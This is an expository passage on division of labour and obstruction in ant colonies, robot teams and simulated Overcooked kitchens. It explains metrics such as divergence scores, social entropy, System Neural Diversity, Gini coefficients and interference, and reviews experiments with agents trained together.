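Idle ants are evidently able to dig. Aguilar and colleagues let groups from three colonies dig for three hours, removed the five busiest ants, and let the others dig for three more. The tunnel grew at much the same rate, 0.58 millimetres per ant before the removal and 0.67 after. The five busiest ants had accounted for 74% of the sightings in the tunnel. After they were removed, a new set of busy ants also accounted for 74%, up from about 10% before. The measurements are rough because they come from only three colonies, and the ants also had at least 12 hours' rest between the two sessions.

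In the threshold model of Theraulaz and colleagues, idle workers would also step in, because undone work raises demand. But removing busy ants also clears the tunnel, so the remaining ants are less likely to be blocked. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Simulations let the researchers change idleness and retreating separately. In a tunnel two cells wide, 30 simulated ants either returned to dig immediately after every load or had unequal chances of going back in, copied from the real ants. The unequal group matched the real digging rate, while the always-active ants got in each other's way. Always-active ants did best only in small groups. Retreating was essential in both cases, because without it as few as four ants could block the tunnel permanently. Aguilar and colleagues then used an algorithm to search for the entry probabilities that produced the longest tunnel. Within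 a few generations, it settled on a distribution much like that of the real ants, whether it started from equal, random or very unequal probabilities. The distribution mattered less in wider tunnels.

A still simpler model has a single lane in which ants can't pass one another. Only the first ant in can reach the end, and any that follow have to reverse, which delays its return. In one version, each ant became more likely to re-enter after a successful trip and less likely after a blocked one. Thirty initially identical ants split into a working half and an idle half. Obstruction can therefore create roles without labels or differences in ability. The model needed an upper limit on each ant's probability of re-entering, since otherwise one ant would take over all the work.

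Real collisions are messier than those in a grid, so the researchers also built robots, up to four of which dug clumps of magnetic plastic balls from a tunnel three robots wide. They programmed three rules and ran three trials for each rule and group size:

- Under the active rule, a robot went back in as soon as it had dropped its load.
- Under the reversal rule, it also went straight back, but gave up if it didn't reach the digging site within a set time.
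- Under the unequal rule, each robot had a different probability of going back in.

With two or three robots, clusters cleared quickly under all three rules. With four, jams spread under the active rule. Two robots got stuck, a third arrived before they were free, and soon all four blocked the tunnel. Unequal entry made clusters rarer, giving up made them shorter-lived, and both rules moved more material than the active rule. The robots had to hold back more than the ants did. Their output peaked when the tunnel held, on average, less than one robot, which Aguilar and colleagues attribute to the robots' limited mobility in tight spaces. These robots followed written rules. Since then, agents in a simulation with a similar tunnel have learned to stay idle, and robots have learned when to enter a tunnel.

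### Argentine ants on a crowded bridge

Crowding does not always reduce output. Poissonnier, Motsch and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental investigation of ant traffic under crowded conditions*, found no density at which ant traffic broke down. In 170 filmed one-hour experiments, bridges 5, 10 or 20 millimetres wide connected colonies of 400 to 25,600 Argentine ants to food. The flow of ants rose steadily up to about 8 ants per square centimetre, then stayed level up to the highest densities, when ants covered 80% of the surface. Flows of cars and pedestrians start to fall at around 40% coverage.

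To find out why, the researchers timed 7,900 ants as they crossed a 2-centimetre stretch. An ant that touched nobody crossed in 0.95 seconds, and each contact added about 0.24 seconds. The number of contacts grew in proportion to density. This is close to the second curve in the table above, where each extra worker adds a fixed delay and output levels off instead of falling. In Lerman and colleagues' simulations, however, each encounter took longer as the group grew, and when four robots were active, one jam trapped the next robot to arrive. Fire ants spend about 0.45 seconds on each contact, and Poissonnier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fire ants did form jams in tunnels at high density.

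The bridge was also an easier place to work than the tunnel. The food lay in many long grooves that all the ants could reach, so no queue for food could back up onto the bridge. The ants also never filled the bridge completely. Even in the largest colonies, they held back from leaving the nest when the bridge was crowded, and density never exceeded 18 ants per square centimetre. Poissonnier and colleagues acknowledge that flow would eventually fall if density kept rising. Their result is therefore evidence about ants that limit their own crowding, as the fire ants do. The Argentine ants differed in doing so before they set out, and only about 1% turned back once they were on the bridge.

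The kitchen is more like the tunnel, because its narrow aisle leads to a single station. A second cook who follows the first into the aisle can't reach the pot any sooner and may block the way out. If there is useful work elsewhere, such as fetching the next dish, the team loses nothing when the second cook stays out.

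## How division of work and blocking are measured

Researchers can't tell from the number of soups delivered whether a cook who stays out of the aisle is fetching the next dish or doing nothing useful. They therefore measure separately who does which subtask, how much each agent does, and how long the agents delay one another.

### The divergence score

Mieczkowski and colleagues measure specialisation by comparing how often each agent performs each subtask. They let a trained pair play and count seven kinds of action: picking up an onion, putting it in the pot, the same two actions for a tomato, picking up a bowl, filling it with soup, and serving. Each count divided by the agent's total gives that agent's mix of subtasks. The divergence score (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far the agents' mixes are, on average, from the team's average mix:

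D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ Pᵢ(a) log₂(Pᵢ(a) / M(a))

N is the number of agents, Pᵢ(a) is the share of agent i's actions of kind a, and M(a) is the average of that share across all agents. A subtask that an agent never does adds nothing to that agent's sum.

Suppose one cook's actions are 80% onions and 20% dishes, and the other's are 20% onions and 80% dishes. The average mix is 50/50, so each cook's sum is

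0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278

and the pair scores about 0.28. An 80/20 split sounds like strong specialisation, but its score is much closer to 0 than to 1. Mieczkowski and colleagues class a pair as specialists from 0.5 upwards, which with two subtasks takes a split of about 89/11.

The score also has a meaning in information theory. Pick one of the agents at random, with equal chances, and then pick one of its actions at random. D is the mutual information between the agent's identity and the action, meaning the average number of bits that the action reveals about who did it. (Mutual information between two agents' actions is a different quantity, which bears on whether the agents depend on each other.)

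The maximum score for N agents is log₂ N, the number of bits needed to identify one of them. Four agents with four separate jobs score 2. Mieczkowski and colleagues give 1 as the score for any number of agents with no overlap, but with more than two agents this is true only if the score is divided by log₂ N. Even after that division, four agents who split two jobs, with two agents on each, score only 0.5.

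A more serious weakness is that the score ignores the order of events. Suppose one cook does only onions for the first half of the game and only dishes for the second, while the other does the reverse. Each half scores 1 on its own, but the whole game scores 0 because both cooks have done the same mix of tasks. The score would be the same if each had made whole soups alone. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions do not cover generalists who switch roles.

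Scoring shorter stretches of the game would reveal the swap, but short stretches make random choices look like specialization. If two cooks each choose between onions and dishes by tossing a coin, and a stretch covers one action each, they differ half the time and score 0.5 on average. With ten actions each, the average falls to about 0.04. Each stretch therefore has to be shorter than the time an agent typically spends in one role, but long enough to contain many actions.

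The score also depends on how the subtasks are listed. In a kitchen with two pots, two cooks who each make whole soups at their own pot score 0 if the list has one "put onion in pot" entry covering both pots. The same behaviour scores 1 if every station has its own entry and the cooks share no stations. The score doesn't measure blocking, because walking and waiting are not on the list.

### Comparing what agents would do

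Two copies of one policy can score 1 if one always stands by the onions and the other by the pot. Testing whether the agents themselves differ requires comparing what they would do in the same situation.

Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, starts by sorting robots into groups with identical policies. If pᵢ is the share of robots in group i, the team's simple social entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

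A team of four identical robots scores 0, three identical robots and one different one score 0.81, two groups of two score 1, and four different robots score 2. But two robots count as different whether they act differently in one rare situation or in all of them, so with complex policies nearly every robot would be in a group of its own and nearly every team would get the maximum score.

Balch therefore also measures how much two robots differ. Their behavioural difference is the share of situations in which they choose different actions, with each situation weighted by how often the two robots met it. In one example, a robot takes red objects to a red bin and another takes them to a blue bin. Their choices differ in 6 of 16 possible situations, or 38%. With Balch's invented visit counts, the weighted difference is 0.60, because the robots spend much of their time carrying objects. (Balch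 prints 0.55, having entered zero for a situation that should add 0.05.)

Hierarchic social entropy combines the two ideas. It groups robots that differ by no more than some amount h, calculates the entropy of those groups, and adds up the results over every value of h from 0 to 1:

S = ∫ H(h) dh

In a team of three cooks, two might differ from each other by 0.2 and from the third by 0.4. For h below 0.2, all three are in separate groups and H is 1.585. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the first two form one group and H is 0.918. Above 0.4, everyone is in one group and H is 0. The total is 0.2 × 1.585 + 0.2 × 0.918, or about 0.50. If the third cook differed from the other two by 0.8, the total would rise to about 0.87, while the simple entropy of three non-identical cooks would be 1.585 in both cases.

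### Diversity and performance in Balch's teams

Balch applied these measures to robots that learned when to use each of several ready-made skills. In simulated soccer, four learners played against a fixed opponent. Each chose between moving to the ball, getting behind it and dropping back, based on whether it was already behind the ball. Under a team reward, every robot was rewarded when the team scored and penalized when it conceded. Under an individual reward, only the robot that scored was rewarded, and only the robot nearest the ball was penalized when the team conceded. Ten teams learned under each reward, and each team played 100 games.

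With the team reward, the learners won by six points to four on average. Every team ended up with one forward, one or two goalies, and one or two players that always tried to get behind the ball. The average simple entropy was 1.5. With the individual reward, every robot became a forward, the entropy was 0, and the teams lost by six points to four. A goalie under that reward would have received penalties for goals conceded and no rewards.

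In foraging, by contrast, more diverse teams performed worse. One to eight simulated robots sorted red and blue objects into bins, and the rank correlation between hierarchic social entropy and performance was −0.96. The team reward again produced the most diverse teams, but these teams collected the fewest objects. Robots rewarded for their own deliveries, or for each step towards a delivery, did about as well as Balch's best hand-written team, whose members were identical.

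Balch suggests that diversity is more likely to help when a task needs several agents, as soccer does, than when one robot can do it alone, as in foraging, but adds that the reason is not certain. The learners' starting policies may also matter. The soccer players began with identical blank policies, so any differences arose during learning. The foragers began with different random policies, so a robot that learned little would remain both unlike its teammates and bad at foraging. High diversity in foraging may therefore partly reflect unfinished learning. The choice of reward also affected both diversity and performance, so the correlation doesn't establish that diversity itself reduced performance.

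### System Neural Diversity

Balch's behavioural difference requires policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, extend the comparison to policies that output probabilities. They record what all the agents observe during play, feed each observation to two agents' policies, and measure the distance between the two outputs. The average over all the observations is d(i, j), the distance between agents i and j. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average over all pairs in a team of n agents:

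SND = 2 Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1)), summed over pairs with i < j

For each observation, Bettini and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one probability distribution into the other. If two robots choose speeds around 1 and 3 metres per second with the same spread, the distance is 2, however small the spread. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the divergence score is built from, would grow without limit as the spread shrank. But the Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the actions, so SND has no fixed maximum and its values are hard to compare across tasks.

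SND and hierarchic social entropy respond differently to team size, as Bettini and colleagues show with simulated robots that learned to drive to assigned goals:

| Team | SND | Hierarchic social entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, each with its own goal | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 8 robots, each with its own goal | 1.43 | 5.21 |
| 8 robots, 4 for each of two goals | 0.81 | 1.91 |

With two robots, both measures equal the distance between the robots' behaviours. Adding robots with new goals raises the entropy but leaves SND almost unchanged. Adding robots that duplicate existing ones lowers SND, since more pairs are alike. The entropy is more useful for finding out how many distinct behaviours a team has, and SND for finding out how different two typical members are.

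SND can also reveal a change that reward does not. Bettini and colleagues trained two simulated robots to travel north together, then added a headwind from which one robot could shield the other. With separate policies, the robots learned to travel one behind the other. When the researchers removed the wind, the reward returned to its earlier level but SND stayed higher, because the robots had kept the formation. When the wind came back, the robots earned the full reward at once.

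In another task, four agents had to steer a rowboat, two on each side, without observing which side they were on. In the best solution, each pair acts alike and opposite to the other pair, which gives an SND of 1.33. Teams held at this value did best, and teams held at 0.5 or 2 did worse.

SND is 0 for copies of one policy, even when the copies behave differently. Bettini and colleagues had two robots carry a rod with an off-centre weight through a gap. Robots sharing a policy could infer from their observations which end they were holding, so they behaved differently and did as well as robots with separate policies, but their SND was 0. The separate policies coped better when the researchers added noise to the observations. The divergence score can be 1 when SND is 0, as with the two copies at the onions and the pot. Two cooks with different policies can also have an SND above 0 and a divergence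 score of 0, if they take different routes or swap jobs at half time but finish with the same mix of subtasks.

### Workload

Neither the divergence score nor SND accounts for how much work each agent does. If one cook carries 30 onions and the other carries one, their task mixes are identical, so the divergence score is 0.

The Lorenz curve, which economists use for incomes, shows how unequally a team shares its work. To draw it, rank the workers from least to most busy and plot the share of all the work done by the least busy 10%, 20% and so on. If everyone does the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the shares, the further it sags below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It can also be calculated directly from the workloads x₁ to xₙ and their average x̄:

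G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Suppose four cooks carry 0, 1, 3 and 6 onions. The least busy quarter does none of the work, the least busy half does 10% and the least busy three quarters do 40%. The differences between pairs add up to 20, or 40 counting each pair twice, and the average workload is 2.5, so G = 40/(2 × 4² × 2.5) = 0.5.

The highest possible value is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.75 for four. Aguilar and colleagues found a value of about 0.75 among 30 fire ants. Two cooks sharing a kitchen could not reach that value, and a team of four would reach it only if one cook did everything.

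How evenly agents share the work is separate from whether they take different roles. Cooks may be equally busy when each keeps to one subtask, or do very different amounts of work on the same subtasks. Goldberg and Matarić's *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks* gives an example of unequal work in the same role. Four physical robots, following written rules, collected small metal pucks in an 11-by-14-foot pen and took them to a home area in one corner. In the "pack" version, all four had the same behaviours, but only one could deliver at a time, and the highest-ranked robot went first. The lowest-ranked robot spent more time waiting, so it travelled only 112 feet on average, compared with 188 and 178 for the two highest-ranked.

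In the "caste" version, three robots brought pucks to a line near home and a fourth took them the rest of the way. The three searchers travelled 353 to 385 feet each, and the fourth travelled only 119. The Gini coefficient for distance is about 0.10 for the pack and 0.17 for the castes, so it is a weak sign that only the castes had different jobs.

The coefficient also depends on the unit of work. Distance traveled is a reasonable stand-in for the energy a robot uses, but a cook who stands at the pot and fills dishes may do a lot of work without walking far.

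### Collisions and lost time

The simplest measure of blocking is the number of collisions. In Overcooked-AI, this would be the number of moves that fail because the other cook is in the way. But agents have more chances to collide in a longer game, and a team can have few collisions because it does very little.

Goldberg and Matarić compared the pack and caste versions with a "homogeneous" version, in which all four robots searched and delivered independently. Each trial ended when the robots had brought home 14 of the 27 pucks. The figures are averages over five trials.

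| Version | Time to finish (seconds) | Collisions | Collisions per 100 seconds | Share of time spent avoiding | Total distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 549 | 16.4 | 3.0 | 27% | 475 |
| Pack | 1,081 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 22% | 623 |
| Caste | 1,447 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 32% | 1,227 |

The homogeneous team had more than twice as many collisions per second as either of the others, but finished in about half the time the pack needed. The castes had the most collisions in total but a low rate, because they took so long. Goldberg and Matarić rejected the caste version. They recommended the pack where collisions could damage the robots, and the homogeneous team where time or energy mattered more.

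They also mapped where the collisions happened. In the homogeneous version, collisions were concentrated near the home area, which suggested making the robots take turns there. In the caste version, there were fewer collisions near home but more in the pen as a whole. A total alone would not have shown that the change had worked where the researchers intended.

The pack's low figures understate blocking because they leave out waiting. A robot that found a puck stopped its motors and exchanged radio messages before delivering it. This took about 16 seconds if no other robot was trying to deliver, and longer if one was. None of this time counted as colliding or avoiding. A fuller measure would include the time spent waiting for other robots and separate it from the fixed time needed for messages.

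*Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers* (Goldberg and Mataric, 1997) proposed using interference to compare teams. It measured interference as the time robots spend colliding, according to *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams* by Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus. Rosenfeld and colleagues found this definition too narrow because some of their simulated teams never collided but still produced less as they grew. They count all the time a robot spends on actual or expected collisions, including replanning and avoidance beforehand and recovery afterwards.

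They tested this measure on eight teams that differed only in how the robots handled conflicts. Groups of 1 to 30 simulated robots collected pucks for nine minutes, with 100 trials for each team and group size. The correlation between interference and output was −0.94. Some correlation is almost unavoidable, because a robot backing away from another is not collecting pucks, but a correlation this strong suggests that conflicts over space explain most of the differences between the teams.

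A more direct way to measure the loss from blocking is to compare a group with robots that can pass through one another, which is possible only in simulation. Ten such robots collected 35.6 pucks. Ten robots that settled each conflict by randomly pushing on or backing off collected 30.5, which is 14% fewer, and ten with no method of handling conflicts collected 8.6, which is 76% fewer.

Time-based measures can also overcount interference. One team used a timer to detect when a robot was stuck, but the timer sometimes went off while a robot slowed down to pick up a puck. As a result, a robot working alone recorded about 1,000 cycles of interference and collected about two fewer pucks than lone robots from the other teams.

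In a kitchen log, the time lost to obstruction can be defined as the share of all the cooks' steps spent on failed moves, backing out of someone's way, or waiting for a station or passage that another cook is using. Failed moves are easy to identify, but identifying this kind of waiting requires judgement, because a cook who stands still may be waiting for a soup to finish cooking.

### Deadlock rate

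The deadlock rate is the share of games in which a deadlock lasts at least k steps. Researchers can find livelocks by looking for stretches of k steps in which the agents move but complete no subtask, even though work is available.

Both tests depend on the choice of k. Rosenfeld and colleagues set their timer to 100 cycles after trying several values. A shorter limit made robots treat normal slow movement as being stuck, and a longer one left real blockages in place for too long. In Overcooked-AI, soup takes 20 steps to cook, so a test with a ten-step limit could count two cooks waiting for soup as deadlocked, unless it also checks whether they are trying to move.

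### Speed-up over one agent

Speed-up is the output of the whole team divided by the output of one agent working alone. Efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of agents, and it is 1 if the agents neither slow nor help one another. Balch also ran the foraging policies on physical robots, in five trials with one robot and five with two. One robot collected 8.4 objects in ten minutes and two collected 14.6, a speed-up of 1.74 and an efficiency of 0.87. The 13% shortfall is only partly due to interference, because the arena held only 20 objects and two robots ran short of them sooner than one did.

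The baseline for a pair's speed-up has to be an agent trained to do the whole job alone. In a cooking task, an agent that learned to rely on a partner for dishes might deliver nothing by itself, which would make the pair's speed-up infinite.

Mieczkowski and colleagues use a formula based on Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, to predict how much a second generalist would speed up the work. If subtask i takes up a fraction f(i) of the total time, and a second cook makes it s(i) times as fast, the predicted speed-up is

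S = 1 / Σᵢ (f(i) / s(i))

Here s(i) is 2 if both cooks can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. If half of the work has room for both, the prediction is 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 1.33. The formula assumes that switching between subtasks takes no time, and it ignores time spent coordinating.

### Three pairs of cooks on the same measures

The following invented log covers three pairs of cooks. Each pair plays one 400-step game in a kitchen where a cook working alone makes 8 soups per game. Each soup takes three onion trips and one dish trip, which includes serving. In the "fixed" pair, one cook does all the onion trips and the other does all the dish trips. The "swapping" pair divides the work the same way but switches roles halfway through the game. In the "cautious" pair, both cooks make whole soups, but one mostly waits outside the aisle and makes only one soup in each half.

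| Measure | Fixed | Swapping | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soups | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Speed-up over one cook | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Divergence score, whole game | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence score, each half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient, by number of trips | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Failed moves | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Steps spent waiting for the partner | 40 | 60 | 280 |
| Share of the cooks' 800 steps lost | 20% | 15% | 35% |

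The cautious pair has a perfect collision score, but it loses the most time and makes the fewest soups. The divergence score for the whole game groups the swapping pair with the cautious pair as generalists, even though the swapping pair divides the work at any given moment as sharply as the fixed pair does. The fixed pair's workload looks unequal only because the coefficient counts trips instead of time. If a dish trip takes three times as long as an onion trip, the pair's 36 onion trips take the same total time as its 12 dish trips, and a coefficient based on time would be 0.

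A deadlock rate has to be measured over many games. Suppose the swapping pair makes 14 soups in every game, while a fourth pair makes 16 in nine games out of ten but deadlocks at the start of the tenth and makes none. The fourth pair has the slightly better average, 14.4 soups, even though it deadlocks in a tenth of its games.

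## Simulation experiments with agents trained together

Two agents that learn side by side often specialize without being told to. To find out which workspaces cause this, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents to cook in thousands of simulated kitchens. They predicted that the agents would divide the work in kitchens where two cooks each making whole soups would delay each other, but not in kitchens with room for both.

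### What a second generalist adds

The prediction comes from the speed-up formula based on Amdahl's law. In its general form, f(i) is still the share of a lone cook's time that subtask i takes up, C(i) is its capacity, meaning the number of cooks who can do it at once, and a team of N generalists speeds up the work by

S = 1 / Σᵢ (f(i) / min(N, C(i)))

If a soup spends half of its total preparation time in the pot and the number of pots is the only limit, two cooks are 1.33 times as fast as one cook when they have one pot, and twice as fast when they have two. If they have one pot and another quarter of the time is spent in an aisle that admits one cook at a time, the speed-up drops to 1/(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or 1.14.

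The formula covers only generalists, so predicting specialization requires a further inference. When S is close to 2, a second generalist nearly doubles the output, which leaves specialists little room to improve on it. A second cook who copies the first adds almost nothing when S is close to 1, and so loses little by doing something else. Mieczkowski and colleagues therefore expected the divergence score to rise as S falls.

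Mieczkowski and colleagues assume that subtasks follow one another without overlapping, which they list as a limitation. This matters when there is only one pot. If one cook prepares the next soup while the other's is cooking, and preparing takes as long as cooking, the pot is never empty and output doubles instead of rising by the third that the formula predicts. The game allows only part of this gain, because a cook carries one onion at a time and has to leave the rest on a counter until the pot is free. Generalists who take turns can still beat the formula, which the researchers describe as an upper bound.

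To apply the formula to a particular kitchen, the researchers estimated each subtask's duration from the shortest path between its stations and allowed ten steps for cooking. The capacity for cooking is the number of pots. The capacity of an aisle is harder to define, so they used edge betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest routes across a floor plan run through a given link between two squares. A doorway joining two halves of a kitchen scores much higher than a link in the middle of an open floor.

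The betweenness score rises as space gets tighter, whereas a capacity has to fall, so using the score as the capacity in the formula would give the doorway room for more cooks than the open floor. Mieczkowski and colleagues treat scores of 0.8 or more as constrained. A cut-off like this avoids the problem if paths at or above it admit one cook and paths below it admit both, but it creates a sudden jump, since a path scoring 0.79 counts as open and one scoring 0.80 as single-file. Betweenness also reflects how many routes depend on a link, not how often two cooks meet there. In a ring-shaped kitchen where both cooks walk clockwise, a link can lie on most of the routes and never cause a head-on meeting.

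### Specialists and generalists in 3,200 kitchens

The main experiment used 14 floor plans, including the original Overcooked-AI layouts and others based on real kitchens. The researchers varied the number and position of the stations and used five recipes, from a single onion to two onions and a tomato. In each of the 3,200 resulting kitchens, they trained five pairs of agents from different random starting points and kept the pair that scored highest.

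The divergence scores had two peaks. Nearly half of the kitchens (48.9%) scored above 0.9, and 22.3% scored below 0.1. By the researchers' cut-off of 0.5, 74.9% of the teams were specialists. Three features of the kitchens had a significant effect:

| Feature | Average divergence score |
|---|---|
| One pot / two pots | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| Few / some / many bottlenecks | 0.61 / 0.69 / 0.86 |
| One / two / three ingredients | 0.54 / 0.73 / 0.67 |

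The total number of stations made no significant difference. Divergence between the cooks did not rise steadily with the number of ingredients. Soups with two and three onions averaged 0.65 and 0.59, while the two recipes with a tomato averaged 0.82 and 0.77, which suggests that adding a second kind of ingredient mattered more than lengthening the recipe. Part of this may come from the divergence score, which counts onion trips and tomato trips separately. Two cooks count as different if one brings the onions and the other the tomatoes, but not if they share the onion trips for an all-onion soup.

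The predicted speed-up and the divergence score had an average correlation of −0.49, so cooks specialised less where a second generalist could add more. The prediction was less useful for classifying individual cases. A statistical model that used only the predicted speed-up labelled 74.2% of them correctly, no better than labelling every team as specialist. Unlike that approach, the model identified most of the generalist teams, but fewer than half of the teams it labelled as generalist actually were.

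Floor size confounded the results, because larger kitchens had more specialised cooks (a correlation of 0.38) even after the researchers accounted for pots and bottlenecks. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every kitchen was a 5-by-5 grid. The kitchens combined six floor plans, one or two pots, four station arrangements and three onion recipes, and ten pairs trained in each kitchen. The share of specialist teams fell to 58%, the correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classification accuracy reached 90.9%.

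Those last two figures come from few cases. Averaging over the four arrangements leaves 36 combinations of floor plan, pots and recipe, and the paper's precision figures are consistent with one mistake on a test set of 11 combinations. The number of pots also had a large effect, with kitchens averaging 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. Five of the six floor plans averaged between 0.30 and 0.40, while the sixth, which had a long divider, averaged 0.75. This experiment's evidence that narrow spaces make agents specialize therefore depends heavily on a single floor plan.

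Mieczkowski and colleagues also tested the formula in two standard environments at opposite extremes of how many agents can act at once. Any number of units can fight at the same time in simulated StarCraft battles, which favours generalists, while each bottleneck in a simple world of moving particles has room for one agent, which favours dividing up the work. The learned teams came close to the formula's prediction in both.

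Because the researchers kept only the best pair from each kitchen, all these results describe the best strategy that training found, rather than what a typical pair ends up doing. That suits a prediction about which strategy earns the most reward. The researchers also plotted the scores for every random starting point, and the distributions look much the same, which suggests that the two peaks don't depend on the starting point. But the same kitchen could still have produced both specialists and generalists, with a small difference in reward determining which pair entered the data.

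When several pairs tied for the top reward, the researchers averaged their divergence scores. A kitchen in which one pair specialised completely and another not at all would score 0.5 and count as specialist. Some of the 28.8% of kitchens that scored between 0.1 and 0.9 may therefore reflect averaging rather than teams with half-formed roles.

### Why larger kitchens produced more specialists

A third experiment tested whether the effect of floor size comes from the task itself or from how the agents learn it. The researchers enlarged a kitchen in seven stages without changing the best way to cook in it. In one version the cooks could explore the added squares, and in the other they could not reach them. The table gives averages for three-onion soup, for which the best strategy has a divergence score of 0, according to Mieczkowski and colleagues.

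| Size | Score, growing area | Reward, growing area | Score, fixed area | Reward, fixed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.31 | 13.7 | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 9.8 | 0.99 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 9.5 | 0.89 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 8.0 | 0.66 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.48 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 8.3 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| 7 (largest) | 0.75 | 6.7 | 0.71 | 6.5 |

When the cooks could use the extra space, specialisation rose with kitchen size (correlation 0.75) and reward fell (−0.86). The cooks specialised even though generalists would have earned more in the same kitchens. The researchers attribute this to specialists being easier to train, because each has to learn only a few routes and stations.

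Mieczkowski and colleagues write that cooks also specialise more as the kitchen grows while the area they can explore stays fixed, but their figures do not show this trend (the correlation is −0.04). Every enlarged kitchen scored higher than the smallest one, but scores among the enlarged kitchens varied with no clear pattern, and each average comes from ten runs at most. Reward fell when the researchers added squares that no cook could reach. This is probably because each cook's network receives 27 numbers for every square, so the inputs grow from 675 in a 5-by-5 kitchen to 2,700 in a 10-by-10 kitchen, and most of them describe empty floor.

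For one-onion soup, larger kitchens did not reliably lower the reward, so the problem seems to arise when a long job is combined with a large space. This also makes the formula useful for diagnosis. If S is close to 2 and the cooks specialise anyway, training may have stopped at a second-best strategy. In the main experiment, the "big room" plan averaged 0.73 and the "cramped room" plan averaged 0.60, the opposite of what crowding alone would predict.

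### Layout or training method

Much earlier work assumed that roles help and looked for ways to produce them. Most algorithms for cooperating agents make all the agents share one network. *LDSA* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a difficulty because many complex tasks seem to call for agents with different abilities, and it presents an algorithm that assigns subtasks to agents as they learn.

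*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a role, a short list of numbers that its network computes from what the agent currently observes. The role sets the weights of the part of the network that ranks actions. Two terms added to the training objective shape the roles. One makes an agent's role predictable from its behaviour over time, so that the role doesn't change erratically from step to step. The other pushes agents with different roles to behave differently. Agents with similar roles can still learn from one another's experience.

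*Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents CDS, a method that rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. Each agent has a small private network in addition to the shared one, and a penalty keeps the private part small unless it is useful. Agents earn a bonus for behaviour that reveals which agent they are, based on the mutual information between an agent's identity and its path through the game. This measure is closely related to the divergence score, so a high score in a team trained this way is weak evidence that the task required roles, since the agents earned extra reward for having them.

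Both methods beat the standard algorithms of their time in simulated StarCraft battles, and CDS also did so in simulated football. Encouraging agents to behave differently can therefore help them find good strategies in some tasks, but these results don't show that it would help in a kitchen with two pots and plenty of room. Amir and colleagues would also ask whether the reward in such a kitchen favours different roles at all.

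Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, varied the slope of the ground and kept the objective the same. Their simulated robots had to bring objects from a source to a nest, and all the robots in a team had the same controller. The researchers bred new controllers from the teams that retrieved the most objects, without rewarding specialisation or suggesting how to divide the job. When the source was at the top of a slope, a robot could drop an object and let it slide most of the way. Teams evolved in which some robots stayed at the top and dropped objects while others collected them below. On flat ground, this division gave no advantage because dropping an object saved no walking.

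The slope made dividing the work worthwhile, but the robots' starting abilities affected how easily that division evolved. A good mix of droppers and collectors evolved most readily when the robots began with ready-made behaviours for each part of the job, although it also evolved from basic movements.

In the kitchen experiments, adding a second pot reduced the average divergence score from 0.68 to 0.28 under the same training method, so layout has a large effect on which strategy prevails. Training also has its own effect, because a larger kitchen pushed the learners towards roles that brought no benefit even though the best strategy had not changed. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports that one training method led small language models to take separate roles in a game called Cleanup but produced no coordination in an Overcooked kitchen.

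*Too Many Specialists* (Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of cooks that follow written rules and do not learn. Larger teams helped with soup, whose steps can run in parallel, but the extra cooks were redundant for steak, whose steps must be done in order. Rigid specialists also created bottlenecks. A division of work that suits a kitchen's layout can therefore still fail if the cooks never help elsewhere.

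### Up to eight robots in a tunnel

Two cooks can block each other, but they can't produce the spreading jams that stopped Aguilar and colleagues' digging robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) trained up to eight simulated robots on a similar job. The robots travel through a narrow tunnel on a grid, pick up pellets at the far end and carry them home, making as many trips as they can in 5,000 steps. A robot that tries to enter an occupied square stays where it is until it chooses a free one.

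Each robot has its own network and learns only from its own experience, by deep Q-learning. The network estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring, and the robot usually picks the move with the highest estimate. A robot receives points for each step towards its destination, for picking up a pellet and for delivering it. It loses points for a collision only if it is carrying nothing. This penalty gives empty robots more reason than loaded ones to give way, much like the right of way among leaf-cutting ants. If the robots learned to let loaded partners through, the reward had already encouraged them to do so.

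This basic method worked well with two robots, but performance fell with more because each robot had to learn while the others' learning kept changing the traffic in the tunnel. Aina and Ha added three things in turn, starting with a shared reward for pickups and deliveries.

The second was a system of digital traces, modelled on the scent trails of insects. Whenever a robot enters a square, a virtual map records that the square is occupied, whether the robot is loaded and what it is doing. The record of occupancy then fades. If it lost 10% of its value at every step, about half would remain after seven steps. Robots read the map's records for the squares around them, so they can detect recent traffic without sending each other messages.

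The map also holds the density of the tunnel, which is the number of robots inside divided by its length. Aina and Ha call this a key reason their method copes with larger teams. But a robot waiting at home could not work out the density from its surroundings, so something else has to count the robots in the tunnel. Real robots would need equipment such as shared servers or radio tags to replace the map. None of the comparisons separates the effect of the density information from that of the local traces.

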